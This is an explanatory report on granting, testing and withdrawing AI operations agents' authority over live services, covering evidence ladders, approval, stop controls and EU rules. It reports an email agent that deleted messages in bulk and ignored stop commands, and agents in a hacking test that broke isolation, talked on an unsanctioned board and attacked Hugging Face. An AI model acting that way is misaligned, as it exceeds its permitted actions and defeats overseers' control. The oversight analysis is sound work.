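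Together these take about 15 hours a month, or 60% of the time the agent saves. The team would still gain the other ten hours and have fewer interruptions at night.

Drills take the most resources, but only they let people practise rare and serious failures safely. Bainbridge warns that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to supply the intelligence. A good drill therefore uses a fault that no runbook covers. In some drills, the agent should make two or three changes and then stop, so that engineers practise taking over a partly finished repair as well as starting one from the beginning.

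Leaving six routine incidents a month to engineers doubles each engineer's practice to 1.5 incidents a month. This also affects customers, because each of these incidents lasts 35 minutes longer, or three and a half hours a month in total. The team can choose daytime incidents that do little harm. The agent can also investigate in the background and show its answer if the engineer has not found the cause within 15 minutes.

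Writing down a cause first also gives the engineer some independent practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. The researchers suggest that software should encourage people to try a problem before it helps them. The people who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with, but writing down a cause takes so little effort that a team needn't wait for better evidence.

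Reed also reports a study in which nurses performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. According to Reed, results held up better when the AI explained the data without making a recommendation. An agent could similarly post its evidence a few minutes before its conclusion.

For the same reason, an engineer who reviews an incident that the agent handled should start with the page and the telemetry, choose the next query, and only then see what the agent did. Reading only the agent's report takes less time but gives little practice. A person should also talk to the people involved, because an agent can summarise only what someone recorded. Reed, for example, knows of an incident that happened because somebody came back from a holiday.

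### How lost skill would show in the team's figures

Average recovery time is a poor measure of engineers' skill. Suppose that before the agent's deployment, the 34 routine incidents took 45 minutes each and the six hard ones took two hours each. Now the agent closes the routine ones in ten minutes each, but the engineers need three hours for each hard one. The overall average falls from 56 minutes to 36, even though the hard incidents take 50% longer.

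The average time for incidents that people handle can mislead in the opposite direction. It would rise from 56 minutes to two hours even if nobody had lost any skill, because people would be left with only the hard incidents. The team has to compare hard incidents with similar earlier ones. It also needs data from a long period, because incident times vary widely. If the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, a 50% rise between two quarters with 18 hard incidents each could easily be chance. Comparing two full years, with 72 in each, would be more convincing.

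Even then, the system may have become harder to repair. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that real disruptions can't by themselves show whether people have lost skill or the tasks have become harder. It recommends measuring people's expertise before automation is introduced and testing them later without assistance. The payment team could run its first drill before it switches the agent on, then repeat drills of similar difficulty and record how long engineers take to find the cause.

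Another measure is how often the guesses engineers write before reading a brief match the confirmed cause. If the match rate falls each quarter, engineers may be losing their understanding of the system. More frequent calls to the same one or two colleagues are also a warning sign.

The team should separately assess engineers who joined after the agent did, since they never had five incidents a month to learn from. If two veterans solve most of the hard incidents, the team's figures can look good until one of them leaves. The team should therefore give the next hard incident to a newer engineer, with a veteran available to help, even though the repair will probably take longer.

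## Raising and withdrawing an agent's authority

Before a team lets an agent do more, it needs evidence that the agent's mistakes are rare, even if engineers can take over and limit the damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that a wrong diagnosis mostly wastes an engineer's time, while a wrong change can damage the service. The evidence therefore has to cover the new actions the agent would be allowed to take, not only its diagnoses.

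### Grades of evidence and a ladder of tests

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for an operations system from E0 to E4, by the strongest test reported for it. The last column of the table adds the questions that each grade leaves unanswered.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | A design that nobody has tested | The design is feasible | Whether it works |
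| E1, benchmark | Prepared data or deliberately caused faults | Which method is more accurate on those cases | How the system copes with faults that arise on their own |
| E2, production replay | Old incidents from a real service | Accuracy on a realistic mix of faults | How much the result owes to hindsight |
| E3, deployment or user study | Engineers using the system, or a trial in shadow mode | People use it | Whether incidents end sooner or do less harm |
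| E4, controlled outcome | A comparison on the live service that measures recovery and side effects | Whether outcomes improved | Whether the result holds for other fixes and services |

A grade covers only the part of a system that researchers tested. If a company has run a data collector in production for a year but has tried its language model only on old incidents, the model's diagnoses have E2 evidence.

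The survey also arranges the tests in a ladder. The lowest rung is static data, and the second is a replay of past incidents. The third is a sandbox, a separate copy of the service where the agent can make changes without affecting customers. The fourth is shadow mode, where the agent investigates live incidents but can't change anything. The top rung is canary production, where the agent makes narrow, reversible changes to the live service.

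Zhao and colleagues' rule limits claims about an agent to the highest rung on which somebody has tested the agent. Sixty successful restarts in a sandbox support the claim that an agent can restart a payment server and check the result, but not the claim that its restarts help in a real outage.

The evidence grades and the rungs don't match exactly. STRATUS repaired running systems in a sandbox, which is a higher rung than replay, but its evidence is only E1 because the faults were artificial.

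Replaying an incident takes care, because its written review contains the answer. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates incidents at Meta but leaves every repair to people. When they replay an incident, the researchers withhold the engineers' discussion, the reviewed outcome and earlier agents' analyses, and where possible they give the agent the data its tools would have returned at the time. Even then, a replay can't reproduce changed permissions, limits on the number of queries, or the timing between systems.

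### What published tests cover

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems and recorded the authority each one exercised in its tests, rather than the authority its designers intended. Fourteen systems give advice, and six investigate with read-only access. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, act on their own within limits, but neither has been evaluated in a controlled comparison on a live service. The only E4 result the survey found is for Narya, which is not a language-model agent.

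None of the 22 was tested as a supervised operator, an agent that makes each change only after a person approves it. Microsoft and Amazon both sell agents that can work this way, so customers who use them like this rely on an arrangement that the audited studies did not test.

Twelve of the systems have E3 evidence, most of it about advice or investigation. Evidence is scarcer at higher levels of authority because testing real changes exposes the live service to the agent's errors.

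The survey's literature search ended in August 2026 and excluded work that offered only marketing claims, so commercial agents may already do more than the published evidence covers. Google reports that its AI Operator needs a person's approval for critical operations but fixes minor incidents on its own.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, by an engineer at Microsoft, makes larger claims for a system that repairs networks. It reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood failures on its own, that under 5% of its repairs are unnecessary, and that none of those affected customers. But the paper gives no counts, and no harm in 50 repairs would be much weaker evidence than no harm in 50,000.

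### Companies' claims about recovery time

Most before-and-after figures from 2025 and 2026 come from companies that build or sell the agents. Google ran one of the better comparisons, an A/B test in which software suggested a likely cause to the on-call engineer for some incidents but not others. The mean time to mitigate an incident (stop the harm) fell by 10%, but Google doesn't give the number of incidents or a margin of error. It also claims a reduction of about 44% for incidents supported by its AI-generated dashboards, but doesn't explain what it compared them with.

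In groups at Meta where experts had written diagnostic procedures for the agent, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter for incidents in which the agent took part. In groups without such procedures, the reduction was 0 to 10%. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the comparison may also reflect differences in adoption, staffing and the mix of incidents. The mix could matter a great deal, because median mitigation time at Meta varies more than tenfold by cause.

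Engineers' effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. If both figures describe the same incidents, effort per minute was about 75% higher when the agent took part. More people may have worked on those incidents.

Other claims have weaker support. AWS says that customers and partners who tried its agent before general release reported "up to 75%" lower recovery times and 94% accuracy on root causes. *Autonomous Incident Response Works*, by the consultant del Águila, repeats a claim by the software company Solo.io that its agents cut response time from four hours to eight minutes. It also cites Western Governors University, an AWS customer, which reported that one investigation took 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. Del Águila himself calls such results carefully selected.

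*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) avoids one of these problems. The study covered one team of eight on-call engineers in two eight-week phases. The agent was active on every incident in one phase, so nobody could save it for the easy ones. However, the researchers were testing their own agent, the agent only gave advice, and other changes between the phases could have affected the results.

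A study of this length also needs many incidents. The illustrative team, with 40 incidents a month, would have about 74 in each phase. If recovery times varied as much as in the earlier comparison of hard incidents, the average recovery time would have to fall by nearly 40% for the study to have a good chance of detecting the change.

### Promoting one kind of fix

A team that wants to give an agent more authority has to gather its own evidence, and should do so separately for each kind of fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a record of approvals and outcomes for each kind. An overall average is a poor guide because the agent's accuracy varies with the type of fault. At Meta, the agent found the exact cause in 45% of all scored incidents, but in 55% of infrastructure and network failures and only 30% of memory leaks and similar faults. A team that relied on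 the average would trust the agent too much in the payment incident.

Zhao and colleagues advise teams to start with a fix that is needed often, can be reversed and can be tested automatically. The shop could start with restarting one payment server when its memory use is above 90%, provided that the other nine are healthy and can carry the current load.

The team begins by replaying old incidents. It gives the agent the telemetry from each one up to the moment of the page, and counts how often the agent proposes a restart when it should and when it shouldn't. The set needs some incidents in which a restart would have done harm, or an agent that always restarts will get a perfect score. The team should also try a fixed rule on the same incidents, because if the rule does as well, the team doesn't need an agent for this fix. Google tests its agent nightly on recent incidents and counts a proposed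 fix as correct only if it gives the exact details, such as which program and which version to roll back.

Next, in shadow mode, the agent records what it would do in live incidents while engineers handle them without seeing its proposals. Somebody has to review each case where the agent and the engineer disagree, since the engineer may have been wrong. If the agent proposes a restart that nobody carries out, shadow mode can't show what the restart would have done to the service.

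At the next stage, a person approves each restart before the agent performs it. The team checks that the agent picks the right server, waits for it to come back up, and then measures latency. This stage should be short for restarts because, according to the approval formula, waiting does more harm than a mistaken restart.

In the last stage, the agent restarts servers without asking, within limits that the platform enforces. It might start with daytime incidents only.

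Before each increase in authority, the survey asks six questions. The answers here are for the payment restarts:

- Which parts of the system, and which period, does each claim rest on? Memory and latency for the named server over the last 30 minutes.
- Which tools can the agent call? Searches of metrics, logs and traces, and one restart command.
- Which calls change the system? Only the restart command.
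- How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to act? It reports "cause unclear" and pages the engineer.
- What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback? The server has to answer payment calls within 500 milliseconds. A restart has no true rollback, so if the server fails this check, the platform blocks further restarts and pages the engineer.
- Which rung of the ladder supports the authority requested? Supervised restarts on the live service.

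### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose an agent has restarted n servers without doing harm. If the true chance of harm per restart is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 60 clean restarts, the harm rate could still be as high as 5%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the team needs 300 clean restarts, or about 475 restarts if one of them does harm.

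The error rate a team should accept depends on how much damage a wrong change could do. In the earlier example of a change that could cost $400,000, approval by an alert reviewer is worth the wait if more than one proposal in 60 is wrong. To show that the error rate is lower than that, the team would need about 180 correct changes in a row.

If the shop has ten restarts a month, it needs six months to collect 60 and two and a half years to collect 300. If it has one risky change a month, it would need 15 years to collect 180. A team can't use its own record to justify automatic authority for a rare fix, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that this is true even when the record has no failures.

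Published thresholds are often easier to meet. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) would let an agent act fully on its own after 100 deployments with 95% success and no policy violations. At the same 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as low as 90% and the violation rate as high as 3%. Del Águila requires 60 days with at least 90% of proposals approved, a typical approval time under five minutes, no actions outside the agent's scope and tested rollbacks. The shop would see about 20 restarts in 60 days, and even if none caused harm, the true harm rate could be as high as 14%. An engineer who approved every proposal without reading it would also meet the conditions on approval rate and approval time.

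The 3/n rule assumes that future restarts resemble the past ones and that each goes wrong independently. Suppose all 60 clean restarts happened on quiet days, when nine payment servers could easily carry the load. During an evening sale like the one described earlier, the same restart would overload the service. The record contains no restarts under that load, and another 240 on quiet days would not reveal the problem. The team can limit the agent to restarts under conditions already tested, or first try restarts under heavy load in a sandbox.

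Restarts in the same incident are not independent. If 63 clean restarts came from seven incidents with nine servers each, they represent only seven decisions, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions rises from 5% to 35%.

### Measures and how they mislead

Once the agent has some authority, the team needs to track how well the agent uses it, but each of the usual measures can look good for the wrong reason.

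| Measure | What the team hopes to see | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | None | Some harm, such as a double charge, may come to light only weeks later |
| Rollbacks | Few | The check that should trigger a rollback may be broken |
| Human overrides | Few | Reviewers may have stopped checking |
| Abstentions, when the agent declines to act | Some, mostly in unfamiliar incidents | Very few may mean that the agent guesses, and very many that it leaves the hard work to people |
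| Missed incidents | Few | The team can count only those it eventually hears about |
| Recovery time | Shorter | The average falls when the agent closes easy cases quickly |

An agent's success rate can look better than it is when it leaves out the incidents the agent declined to attempt. Suppose 100 incidents fall within the agent's permitted scope, and it attempts 40 and fixes 36. Its success rate is 90% on the incidents it attempted but 36% on all the incidents within its scope. Zhao and colleagues therefore want teams to report both numbers.

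When a team uses overrides to judge an agent, it has to observe the reviewers too, because, as *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) warns, careless reviewers also make few corrections. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes recording how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject a request, and how often they open the evidence. If engineers approve more proposals unchanged but rollbacks increase, the team should not promote the agent.

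Companies quote recovery time more than any other measure, but Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used simulations and statistical analysis to show that its average is a poor way to judge an improvement or a trend. De Vesine and Luck, in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, add that the measure creates perverse incentives. For instance, an engineer judged by recovery time might declare an incident over too early.

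The shop would learn more by comparing incidents of one kind, such as memory alerts on payment servers. It could choose at random whether the agent or the on-call engineer handles each alert, then measure the time until payment calls meet their objective again. With only a few such alerts a month, getting an answer would take a long time.

### When to withdraw authority

An agent earns a clean record with particular tools and under particular conditions. Zhao and colleagues would revoke its promotion if the agent, its tools or its conditions changed materially.

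A new model version is the most common reason to review an agent's authority. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats every changed version of an agent as a new candidate. The candidate must pass an audit and then a canary period with limited permissions, a fixed stop condition and someone authorized to stop it. If it fails, the team restores the previous version. For an agent that can change records, the paper suggests that shadow mode or approval of each action may be safer than a live canary.

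If the shop changes models every six months, no model will ever reach the 300 restarts this rule requires. At ten restarts a month, each model will complete about 60 before its successor replaces it. The team can repeat the replay in a day, but it can't speed up the live record.

Much of the safety therefore has to come from limits that stay the same whichever model is in use. At Google, separate software checks the available capacity and the limits on simultaneous changes before any fix, whether a person or an agent requests it. If the shop's platform blocks any restart that would leave too few servers to carry the load, that protection stays in place when the model changes.

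A change in the agent's tools is a less obvious reason. If the restart command starts to accept a group of servers as well as a single one, the agent can do much more damage. Permissions also grow in small steps. Del Águila describes teams that allow restarts, then changes to memory limits, then rollbacks in a test environment and finally rollbacks in production, without anyone reviewing the total. A written list of permitted actions and services makes this growth visible.

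An agent that loses telemetry should have its authority suspended at once. For example, if the payment servers stop reporting memory use, the agent can no longer tell which server to restart or whether the restart worked.

Engineers should set a threshold for how far overrides can rise before an agent loses authority, because some variation is normal. If they usually override two of every 50 actions, six or more overrides in a batch of 50 would happen by chance about once in 70 batches. That is rare enough to justify withdrawing authority while someone investigates. A single seriously harmful action should also be enough to withdraw authority, even if overrides haven't risen.

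*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, makes promotion slow and demotion immediate. Any team member can demote an agent without formal approval. Software can also demote agents automatically. In the system that *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes, too many failures with one kind of incident lower the agent's authority for that kind, and a jump in failures overall can return the whole system to giving only advice. Google's software can also withdraw authority for a single action, sending the request to an engineer for approval if the risk is unusually high.

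Once the agent's authority to restart servers is withdrawn, restarts have to wait for a person. The shop can reduce these delays by keeping an ordinary script that restarts one server at a time under fixed conditions. The agent can continue to investigate with read-only access, and its proposals in shadow mode give the team its first evidence on whether to restore the authority.

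## Must a human keep the final decision?

Tests can show that an agent restarts payment servers safely, but they can't settle whether a company should let software make the final decision about a service customers depend on. Engineers who agree about the tests still disagree about this, partly because "the final decision" can mean the right to accept a diagnosis, to authorise a change, to stop or override the agent, or to set the rules it works under.

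### Four positions

Tane gives agents the largest role. He wants them to respond first to every alert and to page a person only when they meet something new. Engineers would judge the work instead of doing it. He thinks an investigation should end in a code change, which the agent writes and submits for review as a pull request with the evidence attached. An engineer then accepts or rejects the change.

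But in Tane's diagram of the process, the agent can also make a repair by "automation", without asking anyone, and he doesn't explain which repairs belong there. In the payment incident, the right permanent repair is a pull request that makes the new version empty its cache, but it doesn't help customers until someone has tested and released it. The restart or rollback that gets orders moving again would presumably be automatic, so the agent would make the urgent change alone and an engineer would approve the one that can wait.

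Lorin Hochstein answers Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on his blog, Surfing Complexity. He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to fix many of their incidents, but he worries about the complex incident that the agents can't fix. Tane assumes the agents will page someone, whereas Hochstein expects them to attempt repairs that make the incident worse. The people who eventually arrive would then have to understand the original fault and the agents' behaviour together.

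His reasoning comes from control theory. According to Ashby's law, a controller that has to handle more states of a system must itself be more complex. An agent that can deal with almost any incident is therefore extremely complex, and people will struggle to predict what it does outside the conditions it can handle.

A third position is that authority should be granted separately for each kind of action, according to the evidence. Zhao and colleagues take this view, and in their scheme each higher level of authority requires stronger safeguards as well as a stronger model. Nispel, in TechRadar, compares an agent to a junior engineer, who gradually earns full access to the live service.

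The comparison is useful but incomplete. A manager who has watched an engineer handle restarts well can guess how that engineer will approach a rollback. If Hochstein is right that agents behave in unfamiliar ways, a team has little basis for making the same guess about an agent.

Nispel also supports a fourth position, that a person's signature provides no control if the person lacks the time or knowledge to refuse. Huang cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who says AI agents create a new kind of agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for others to serve those people's interests. Huang argues that the further a human decision is from the agent's eventual action, the harder it is to claim that the person authorised the result.

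Huang describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent sort her email and told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she agreed. The agent's memory system lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she shut down the process herself. She had kept the right to approve deletions and the right to stop the agent, but she could enforce them only through a control outside the agent.

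| Decision right | Tane | Authority by kind of action | Critics of sign-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a diagnosis | The agent, unless it can't solve the incident | A person, except for faults covered by a tested automatic repair | People who can test the agent's reasoning |
| Authorise a change | A person for code fixes, nobody for "automation" | A person, until tests support automatic action | A person approves the outcome and the limits in advance |
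| Stop or override the agent | Not discussed | A person | A person, through a control that works without the agent's cooperation |
| Set the rules | Not discussed | People | People |

The table omits Hochstein because he warns of a danger without proposing how to divide the decisions. Agents would not set their own rules under any of the four positions. The positions differ mainly on who authorises changes, although Tane would also let agents accept many diagnoses.

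### Speed and the number of changes

An agent can act within seconds, while an engineer paged at night may need several minutes to reach a laptop. If the harm grows faster than the engineer can respond, some damage will occur while the agent waits for approval.

A reader of Hochstein's post mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated a disused program that kept sending orders to the market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which also contained the disused program and began to send unwanted orders too.

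The case supports Tane because people reacted too slowly for losses of that size. But it also supports Hochstein, because a faster agent with the same wrong diagnosis would have made the same rollback sooner. Knight most needed an automatic limit that halted trading when orders exceeded a set amount, whatever the cause. Where continuing costs far more than stopping, speed is a better argument for letting software halt a system than for letting it choose a repair. A shop can't copy this directly, because halting payments loses every order.

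The speed argument is also weaker when a problem builds slowly. In the payment incident, an agent that reported the rising memory use at 14:15 would have given engineers 25 minutes to decide before the page went out, so faster detection would have helped more than faster approval.

Coding agents let teams release software much faster, and Tane also argues that the time people need to find out what broke now limits how fast teams can go. Suppose a team of eight has 40 incidents a month, all caused by its own changes. At Google's average of six hours per incident, the incidents take 240 hours, or 19% of the team's working time. If coding agents triple the number of changes and the same share cause incidents, the team has 120 incidents a month, which take 56% of its time.

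The team could use agents for much of that work, as Tane suggests, or it could release fewer changes. Tane treats limited human attention as an obstacle to faster releases, but limited attention also restricts how many faults a team puts into its service. If each release is still as likely to fail, an agent that repairs incidents quickly may encourage the team to release more often and so cause more incidents.

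Tane's yes-or-no decision on fixes looks practical. Even 120 fixes a month are only about six per working day, which engineers could review in an hour at ten minutes each. Reading every ordinary change would be much harder, because Tane has seen a single engineer ship more than ten a day. If all eight engineers did so, spending ten minutes on each change would take the team more than 13 hours a day. He proposes that an agent test each change against the live system's data before it goes out, for example by checking whether a database update would block customers' writes. Engineers could then focus on the few changes the agent marks as dangerous, though they would depend on it to find them.

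### Mistakes by people and by agents

Supporters of automation point out that people cause outages too. Zhao and colleagues cite classic studies in which operators' actions were a prominent source of failure. In one of the best known, *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson found that operator error was the largest cause of failure in two of the three services they examined.

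In February 2017, an Amazon engineer trying to take a few servers in the company's storage service offline mistyped part of the command and removed many more. The service and many websites that relied on it failed for several hours. Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave too little capacity. That limit would also stop an AI agent that made the same mistake.

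These cases show that human approval doesn't make a change safe, but they don't show that agents are safer. People have made most of the changes to live services, so they have caused most of the outages. If engineers make 1,000 changes and cause ten outages, while an agent makes 50 changes and causes one, the engineers have caused ten times as many outages but the agent's outage rate is twice as high. A fair comparison would need similar changes made under similar conditions, and a count of the failures that engineers prevented, which rarely appear in incident records.

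Hochstein worries more about how agents fail than how often. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 joined the attack. Hochstein says anyone would call a colleague unreasonable for using undisclosed software flaws to get past their own company's security. He expects more advanced models to be even harder to predict.

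A hacking test rewards breaking in, while an agent with a single command for restarting payment servers arguably has far fewer ways to do something unexpected. This difference is reassuring only if the platform enforces the one-command limit, because the agents at OpenAI were also supposed to be isolated.

The risk that an agent will behave in unfamiliar ways is also a weak argument for having a human approve each action. An engineer can refuse a dangerous command only if they recognise the danger, and they may miss it in the kind of unexpected approach Hochstein fears. Narrow permissions and a reliable stop mechanism work even when nobody has predicted what the agent will try.

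### What the telemetry doesn't show

A person may know about consequences that no metric records. Suppose the 14:00 payment release also introduced a new sales tax rate that became law that day. A rollback would make payments fast again but charge every customer the wrong tax. The service's metrics would all look healthy, so an agent that judged the repair by latency and completed orders would report success.

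A team can give the agent some of this information by connecting it to the release notes, the marketing calendar and a list of legal deadlines. The on-call engineer may not know about the tax change either, especially at night, so requiring approval from any engineer on duty doesn't solve the problem. The agent has to ask the person who knows, or the team has to record in advance which releases nobody should roll back without asking.

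More information can't settle every such question. If the old version might charge some customers twice, the shop has to choose between that risk and losing orders for another ten minutes. An agent can estimate both losses, but somebody has to decide how much risk the shop may take with its customers' money. For foreseeable cases, a team can make that choice in advance by setting a limit. In other cases, the agent should ask someone with the authority to choose, who may be a manager rather than an engineer.

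### Who answers for a mistake

A person can answer for a rule as well as for an individual change. If the service owner lets an agent restart one server at a time and a permitted restart does damage, the owner is accountable for having allowed it. People who want a human to approve every change often argue that somebody has to answer for it, but a rule like this also meets that requirement. Accountability may be clearer under the rule than when an engineer hurriedly approves a change, because the owner had time to think about the rule.

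A required approval can put responsibility on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technology.

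An engineer who approves the payment rollback at 14:55 could end up in this position. Suppose the request shows rising memory use on nine servers but doesn't mention that the release changed how the service stores payments. The engineer has three minutes to answer and approves the rollback. Customers pay twice, and the engineer's name is on record next to the change.

A fairer judgment would consider what the engineer could have known, whether there was time to check, and whether the engineer could have refused without being overruled. An engineer who ignores a clear warning is responsible for ignoring it. If the request contained no warning, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided what such requests must include.

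Nispel warns that once approval has become a habit, a company can't easily tell who was responsible for an outage. He adds that a record of what an agent did shows little about why it did it. Huang suggests that an instruction is a licence rather than a task if nobody can specify the expected outcome. When something goes wrong, the question is then who is responsible for an outcome that nobody specified. "Fix the payment service" is a licence, while "Restart server 4 once and stop if it doesn't answer payment calls normally" is a task, and someone can check whether the agent stayed within it.

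Many approvals are weak checks, but that alone doesn't justify removing them. Even tired reviewers catch some mistakes, and having to sign off gives an engineer a reason to look. A team that removes an approval step without adding a limit or an automatic check may have fewer chances to stop a bad change.

### When automation outranks a person

Aviation regulators have had to decide what pilots should do when a machine and a person give them opposite instructions. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If a collision could be less than about half a minute away, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

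On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and some of his radar's warning functions. He noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the DHL plane to descend.

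The passenger jet's crew followed the controller, while the DHL crew followed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. Germany's accident investigators found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

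TCAS is a strong but narrow precedent for letting a machine overrule a person. It takes priority over the controller on one manoeuvre for less than a minute, during which the controller loses the right to authorise a change of altitude. The pilots normally still fly the aircraft and can refuse a TCAS instruction that is dangerous. The authorities keep the power to set the rules, including the one that gives TCAS priority.

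Several conditions justify giving TCAS priority over the controller. People have too little time to discuss the conflict, and TCAS has current information that the controller lacks. It selects from a few vertical manoeuvres that engineers have tested extensively, and it coordinates with the other aircraft. A standing rule to restart one payment server when the others can carry the load meets some of these conditions. An agent that invents a repair for an unfamiliar fault, however quickly, meets almost none.

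Aviation also provides the opposite example in the Boeing 737 MAX, which Hochstein cites. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The flight-control software had the authority to push the aircraft's nose down based on one sensor, without checking a second. When that sensor was faulty, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and they didn't manage to override it in time.

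The most useful lesson from Überlingen for an operations team is to decide before an incident who has priority. If an engineer rolls back the payment service while an agent restarts the same servers, each action may be sensible on its own but make the other fail. A lock that lets only one of them make changes prevents this. The team can give the agent priority for a tested restart and the engineer for everything else, as long as both know the rule.

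Überlingen also bears on accountability. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the controller's employer, of negligent homicide. The court looked beyond the controller who gave the fatal instruction to the people responsible for his working conditions.

### What law and official guidance require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

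Those duties protect the right to stop or override a system, and give people the means to judge its conclusions. They don't require a person to authorise each action. Article 14 requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera images. Two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. Because lawmakers wrote an explicit approval duty for this one use, it is hard to argue that the general duty of oversight implies one for all others.

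Huang objects that Article 14 does not specify whether people must oversee individual operations or the overall outcome. Article 26 of the same Act partly addresses the worry about uninformed approvers by requiring companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, but most operations agents probably fall outside it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft excludes systems that only inform people or optimise performance. An EU country must also have formally identified the operator as critical. The services listed include internet exchange points and the domain name system.

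The shop's payment agent fails both tests, since lost orders aren't physical harm and an ordinary shop isn't a critical operator. An agent that writes incident briefs for a domain name provider would not be covered either. An agent that shuts down overheating equipment at a critical data centre to prevent a fire could be covered.

The boundary is less certain for an agent whose mistake could cut off a service that hospitals need. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) focuses on physical protection, but the Commission published it in May, before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The new law excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or service efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. It could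 therefore cover some agents that the draft would leave out. The draft also states that it isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human approver. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. The draft also excludes systems that produce a specific recommendation from the exemption for "preparatory" tasks, so a read-only agent that proposes a fix couldn't rely on that exemption.

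The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, the duties generally apply only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing an agent's model might count as such a change.

Financial firms face stricter rules about changes to their systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment institutions and many other financial firms since January 2025. It makes each firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify system changes. The detailed rules require those who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. In an emergency, a firm can make the change first and approve it afterwards, with safeguards.

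DORA doesn't explicitly require a human approver, so a standing approval for a narrow kind of restart might satisfy it. An agent that proposed, approved and carried out its own rollback would probably violate the independence rule. An ordinary shop doesn't have to follow DORA, but a licensed payment company that processes the shop's orders does.

Britain's financial rules focus on the result. Since March 2025, banks, payment firms and others have had to keep their important services within an "impact tolerance", the most disruption the firm considers tolerable. A firm could exceed that limit if it waits too long for human approval or if its agent makes an outage worse.

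Official security guidance is more cautious about machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, covers language models, agents and older machine learning in systems that control physical processes, such as water treatment. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, and that operators should limit how much AI actively controls them without a human in the loop.

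The agencies' advice depends on what the AI system does. If it only makes recommendations, operators can put these through their existing change process. If it controls equipment directly, problems can grow before anyone notices, so the agencies recommend safety thresholds at which a person steps in. They also want operators to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, and to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from any person's.

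The table separates duties to oversee from duties to approve.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Duty to oversee | Duty to approve each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 for those on the Act's list | Yes, including the ability to override and stop | No, except for remote biometric identification |
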